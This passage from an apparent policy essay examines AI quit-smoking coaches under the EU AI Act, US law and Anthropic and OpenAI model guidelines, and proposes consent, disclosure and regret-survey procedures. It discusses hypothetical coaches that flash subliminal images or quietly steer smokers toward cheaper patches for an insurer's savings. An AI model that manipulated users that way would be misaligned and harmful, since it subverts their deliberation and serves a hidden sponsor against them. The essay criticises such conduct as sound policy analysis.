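One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. Quitting may cause some discomfort and stress, but the Commission regards this as temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the health benefits. It concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits".

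That last remark limits the chatbot's aim but not its method, since subliminal techniques are hidden by definition. The example also doesn't mention consent, which the Commission relies on in two similar cases. The Commission says software that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language isn't manipulative if it works transparently and users freely choose it. It also accepts subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents.

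The exception for medical treatment comes from the Act's introduction, which the European Commission's *Recital 29* reproduces. The ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. A quit-smoking coach that a clinic uses as part of treatment could qualify. A coach that anyone can download from an app store probably could not, but under the Commission's reasoning its developer wouldn't need the exception, because helping people quit does them little harm.

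### Influence that harms nobody and that users would reject

A harm test permits some influence that users would reject if they were told about it. Suppose a man installs an AI coach to help him cope with cigarette cravings, and it flashes images at him too briefly for him to notice. He stops smoking. Six months later he reads about the images and is furious, although still glad to have quit. He regrets the influence in the sense that matters for legitimacy, but the European ban would probably not cover it because it did not harm him.

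*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the "process harm" that manipulation always causes, by subverting a person's own deliberation, from the "outcome harm" it may also cause. The paper notes that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also separates disrespect for a user's autonomy from any damage that follows.

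There are good reasons to keep the harm test in a ban with such large fines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A company needs to know what it may do before it risks 7% of its turnover. Sunstein argued in The Guardian that a moral right not to be manipulated can be broad, but a legal right should focus on the worst cases. His worst cases include people bound to terms they would have refused with full knowledge, so even his narrower legal right depends partly on what people would accept.

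Other European laws fill some of the gap. The Commission points out that EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds that data protection law requires companies to use people's data fairly. The man with the flashing images might have a case under either. A coach that falls outside Article 5 therefore escapes the heaviest penalty, but it may still be unlawful or unacceptable to its users.

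The law has also changed since the guidelines appeared. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions two new prohibitions and a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. One of these changes, a ban on "nudification" apps, took effect on 2 December 2026 but doesn't affect coaches, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The transparency rules matter more because they require developers to let people know when they are talking to an AI. Authorities began enforcing them on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But a smoker who knows that a coach is an AI may still not know how it is trying to influence them.

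### Wellness software in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, and its rules for wellness software mostly concern safety and medical claims. A 2016 law excludes software from the FDA's medical device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The agency also leaves most low-risk wellness products alone under guidance it reissued in January 2026. Under separate guidance on medical software, it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for functions such as motivational messages to smokers trying to quit.

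A coach that only encouraged smokers would probably not need FDA review. One that claimed to treat nicotine dependence, or that set the dose of a drug, might need it. Whether a coach needs review does not depend on whether users would accept its methods.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Unfairness is another harm test, because it requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Deception requires only a statement or omission that would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A company that concealed subliminal images or a sponsor's interest might therefore face a deception case even if its users became healthier.

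### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Many coaches, including Bloom, run on a general model from a large developer, so the developer's rules affect them too. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The subliminal quit-smoking chatbot would fail this check even if it improved users' health.

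OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises often. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and lists psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering them. Neither company's rule requires significant harm, so both are stricter than Article 5 as written.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
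|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No exploiting of weaknesses or biases, and no influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing | No steering towards an agenda of the model's own |
| Reliance | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | No encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant |
| Considered wishes | Weigh a person's long-term well-being as well as their request, without being paternalistic | Point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals, then respect their decision |

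Anthropic's standard for reliance is close to endorsement as defined here. A smoker might happily rely on a coach to remember their quit date, but not want to need it for every craving. OpenAI's approach to long-term goals would suit someone who asks the coach for permission to have just one cigarette. The coach could remind them that they wanted to quit, then leave the decision to them.

Both companies leave the model to guess what a user would want on reflection. A general chatbot often has to guess, but a coach that works with someone for months can ask. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. Businesses that build on these models can give them instructions that users never see. Anthropic doesn't let these businesses use Claude against users, for example by having it create false urgency, but a sponsor can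 influence people's choices in ways that are much harder to spot.

### A health nudge that serves an insurer

Imagine a health insurer offers a free AI coach to 10,000 customers who smoke. The insurer wants them to quit, because ex-smokers eventually cost less to treat. It also pays for whatever they use to quit. Suppose a prescription drug helps 20 in every 100 people quit, nicotine patches help 15, and the drug costs the insurer $400 more per person.

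The coach truthfully tells customers that patches are a popular choice and that they can start today. If the message moves 1,000 people from the drug to the patches, the insurer saves $400,000 and about 50 fewer people quit.

No individual customer could show that the message harmed them, because it lowered each one's chance of quitting by five percentage points and most would have carried on smoking with either product. The European Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but it says that the effect on each individual must be significant. It also notes that accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way, so the message might break consumer law. It is much less certain that the message would meet all four conditions of Article 5.

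If an independent clinic had sent the same message, customers could reasonably have taken it as advice. The insurer, however, sent it partly to save money, and a customer who knew that might ask about the drug. People therefore need to know about the sponsor's interest for their acceptance to count as informed. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* goes further and includes such an interest in its definition of manipulation, which it describes as covertly using someone's decisions to serve the manipulator's own ends.

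Every coach has a sponsor with an interest. Even a public health service may have a tight budget. That isn't a reason to forbid a coach. For most of the programme, the insurer and the smoker want the same thing. The coach needs to disclose where their interests diverge, and "Sponsored by your insurer" doesn't do that. A better notice would read: "Your insurer pays for this coach. The insurer saves money if you quit, and also if you choose patches over the prescription drug."

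The smoker's records could also affect insurance prices. American law lets many insurers charge smokers up to 50% more, so a recorded lapse could be expensive. In Europe, Arthur Cox reports that the guidelines allow car insurers to base prices on driving data if increases are proportionate to the driver's risky behaviour, and a health insurer might argue for something similar. The AI Act treats software that assesses risk in health insurance as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed the extra duties this brings. Until the law is clearer, the simplest protection is to keep the coach's records away from anyone who sets prices, because people will find it hard to be honest about a cigarette that might cost them hundreds of dollars.

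### A consent and review procedure for a quit-smoking coach

The rules above are mostly about what developers should avoid. The trials and ethical arguments also suggest a procedure for checking whether a coach's influence is legitimate. The last column of the table shows how well each step is supported.

| Step | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The smoker chooses whether to quit, cut down or think it over, and can change this at any time | Trial evidence, but from exercise programmes |
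| Disclosure | The coach explains its methods, who pays for it and what its software learns to increase | Argued from ethics |
| Permissions | The smoker decides separately about prompts, location, memory, sharing data and taking part in research | Argued from ethics |
| Stopping | One word ends the messages and the data collection, and the smoker keeps their records | Trial evidence that people use such an option; the rest argued from ethics |
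| Renewal | After one, six and 12 months, coaching pauses unless the smoker chooses to continue | Untested |
| Fewer prompts | After the first month, a random half of smokers get half as many prompts | Untested for smoking coaches, though trials have used similar methods |
| Regret | The smoker answers questions about the influence after one, six and 12 months | Untested |

Users set their goal before the first coaching conversation because a persuasive coach could change it. The evidence for this step is thin, because choosing one's own goal worked well in the ENGAGE trial, but that trial was about walking. Smoking trials have mostly enrolled people who already wanted to quit, so they can't show what happens when a coach accepts "I'd like to think about it" as a goal.

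Disclosure should describe techniques in terms that a smoker can judge. "If you tell us that you smoke when you argue with your partner, we may message you in the evening" lets smokers decide whether they mind, whereas "We use personalised behavioural support" is too vague for that. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists telling users when a system's output is meant to influence them among its practical measures. Developers should also say what the software learns from. A smoker may be happy for it to learn which messages prevent a cigarette, but object if it learns which ones they open.

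Separate permissions matter because people can want some parts of a coach and not others. A smoker who refuses location tracking should lose only the messages that depend on location. If refusing one permission shuts down the whole coach, the developer is in effect asking users to accept everything or nothing.

The Nudge study is good evidence that people use an easy way to opt out, some only after months of messages. It doesn't show that an easy opt-out helps anyone quit smoking. Opting out might hurt people who do it during a bad week, so the coach could offer a pause alongside the option to leave, as long as it offers the pause only once.

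The test of fewer prompts should randomly assign each smoker to full or half prompting for two months. If the coach instead sent everyone fewer messages in the second month, annoyance might fall only because the hardest weeks were over. Randomising each smoker week by week, as in a micro-randomised trial, works well for measuring annoyance but badly for measuring abstinence, since a lapse in a week with fewer prompts can lead to smoking in the next. The team should decide beforehand how many extra relapses it would tolerate, and stop early if the half-prompted group does clearly worse. If the groups do about equally well, the extra messages interrupted people without helping them stay abstinent.

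### Asking about regret

The regret survey should have separate questions about the goal and the influence. It could first ask whether the smoker is glad they tried to quit. It could then explain how the software chose its messages and what effect they had on average, and ask whether the smoker is glad to have been influenced this way. It could also list the techniques and ask which ones the smoker would rather the coach had not used. The possible answers must include "neither glad nor sorry", so that indifference is not counted as endorsement or regret.

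Each date has its own purpose. After a month, people still remember the prompts well and have recently been through the worst cravings. By six months, many will have relapsed, and the team can compare their answers with the answers of those who succeeded. After a year, most will have had time to see what the coaching did for them, and may judge the coach less by how they felt about it at the time. The team should also ask at the start which methods people would accept, much as the genome-sequencing study first recorded attitudes to sequencing.

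Someone other than the AI coach should ask these questions, both of people who stayed and of people who left. A smoker may be reluctant to criticize a coach to its face after it has been kind to them for six months.

The answers also need to go to someone who can change the coach. Prégent and Grinbaum suggest collecting complaints of manipulation and responding with corrections, design changes or restrictions on use. A reviewer could decide in advance, for example, that the coach must drop any technique that more than one in ten users wish it had not used. That number is arbitrary, but a limit the company set after seeing the results would be less useful.

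AI coaching agents need further review after launch, because developers update the models and the software goes on learning. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed AI agents, calls for rules that specify when a single certification is enough, when an agent needs continuous checks, and who can suspend its approval. It also points out that the logs a reviewer needs can become a form of surveillance. A smoker's logs, for example, might record every lapse and the argument that preceded it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest limiting access by role and disclosing only what a review requires. A reviewer might then see the coach's messages about a disputed technique without the smoker's name or the rest of the conversation.

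### An audit with 400 missing answers

Suppose 1,000 people enrol with an AI coach and the company surveys all of them after six months. Of the 600 who answer, 480 endorse the coaching, and the company announces that 80% of users endorse it.

The 80% is correct for the people who answered, but the claim is about all 1,000 users, and nobody knows what the other 400 think. Without further information or assumptions, the team can say only that the true share of users who endorse the coaching lies between 48% (480 out of 1,000), if none of those 400 endorses it, and 88% (880 out of 1,000), if all of them do.

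| Share of the 400 silent users who endorse | Total endorsing | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 48% |
| 30% | 600 | 60% |
| 50% | 680 | 68% |
| 80%, the same as those who answered | 800 | 80% |
| All | 880 | 88% |

The 80% figure is accurate only if users who didn't answer the survey resemble those who did. That is unlikely, because people who disliked a coach have less reason to answer its company's survey. The lowest possible figure, which assumes that no silent user quit smoking, is also unlikely, because some will have quit and forgotten about the survey. But 80% is close to the top of the possible range, so it is misleading to read it as a middle estimate.

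A conventional margin of error would make the result more misleading, because it would suggest precision while ignoring the 400 missing people. For 600 answers, the margin is about three percentage points either way, so the company could report "80%, plus or minus 3". That range accounts only for chance in drawing the sample.

The company should report a separate range for regret. If 40 of the 120 people who didn't endorse the coaching say they regret it, and the other 80 are indifferent, the company could report that fewer than 7% of respondents regret it. Among all users, the share could be from 4% to 44%, depending on how many of those who didn't respond regret it.

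The best remedy is to get more answers. The team could choose 100 of the 400 silent users at random and try hard to reach them, by phone and with payment for their time. If it reaches 90 and 45 of them endorse the coaching, then between 45 and 55 of the 100 endorse it, depending on the ten it missed. Applied to all 400, that gives 180 to 220 people, which puts endorsement among all users at 66% to 70%. Because the 100 are a sample, the team should widen this range by about three points at each end. The range would then be about ten points wide, down from 40 before the follow-up.

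The starting 1,000 should include everyone who enrolled, even people who almost stop using the app after a week, as most iCanQuit users did. A company that surveyed only its active users could get a 95% response rate and still miss most of the people with complaints.

### Objections to the procedure

People already click through consent requests without reading them, and this procedure adds more. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that US law has come to rely more on consent even as doubts grow about whether it can do its job when the parties are often so unequal in power and information. Combining each renewal with the regret survey can limit the burden to three short interruptions a year, far fewer than the coaching itself causes. More importantly, several of the protections work even for people who read nothing: coaching pauses by default, the insurer can't see the records,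 and a reviewer can remove a technique.

Asking for consent could also lead to more deaths, since fewer smokers will enrol. Suppose a coach raises the quit rate by five percentage points among people who use it. Of 10,000 smokers, 1,900 would use it if the health service enrolled everyone automatically, and 1,200 would if they had to sign up first. Automatic enrolment would produce 95 extra ex-smokers and signing up would produce 60, a serious difference of 35 people.

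Most of that loss is avoidable, because a smoker has to open a coach before they can talk to it. The health service could send everyone a ready-made account and have the coach ask for consent when they first open it. If one in ten of the 1,900 then declined, the coach would still produce about 86 extra ex-smokers. The remaining loss of nine or ten comes from people who looked at the offer and declined, and a health service has to accept some losses of that kind. The case for waiving consent is much stronger for a few plain reminders, because there is nothing to open.

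Some critics will find AI coaching paternalistic, since a coach exists to get people to do what is good for them. But the smoker sets the goal and can drop it. This is a better answer than the one *Manipulation-Free Nudging* (Sunstein, 2025) gives to similar complaints, which is that nobody can avoid influencing choices, so it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general. That argument is partly right, and the procedure lets users object to particular nudges. But an AI coach does far more than arrange options, and a developer could easily choose not to message someone five times a day.

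The procedure itself is mildly paternalistic, because a smoker can't waive the sponsor notice or agree to coaching for life. But the one-sentence notice about an insurer takes only a few seconds to read, and people can't make an informed decision to ignore an interest they have never heard of.

Users who want firm pressure raise the hardest objection. A smoker may say that gentle coaches have failed them and ask for one that nags, scolds and keeps pushing when they say no. Respecting their decision seems to require giving them that coach. The Commission's language-learning example supports this view, because even subliminal techniques are acceptable in it if the user understands and chooses them.

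A coach can agree to scold a smoker who asks for it, within limits. The smoker would choose the kind of pressure while calm, see sample messages, and try it for a week before deciding on a longer period. The trial matters because people often misjudge such arrangements in advance, as many gym members did when they signed commitment contracts. Scolding would be unsuitable for someone with an eating disorder or depression, and the coach should stop if the person's replies suggest it is making them feel worthless.

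Such a smoker might also want the coach to be hard to leave, because they expect to try to leave at the worst moment. This conflicts with making it easy to stop. One compromise is to let them stake money that they lose if they leave before the end of the week, while the messages and tracking still end as soon as they say stop. No trial seems to have tested whether this penalty would be strong enough for the people who ask for it.
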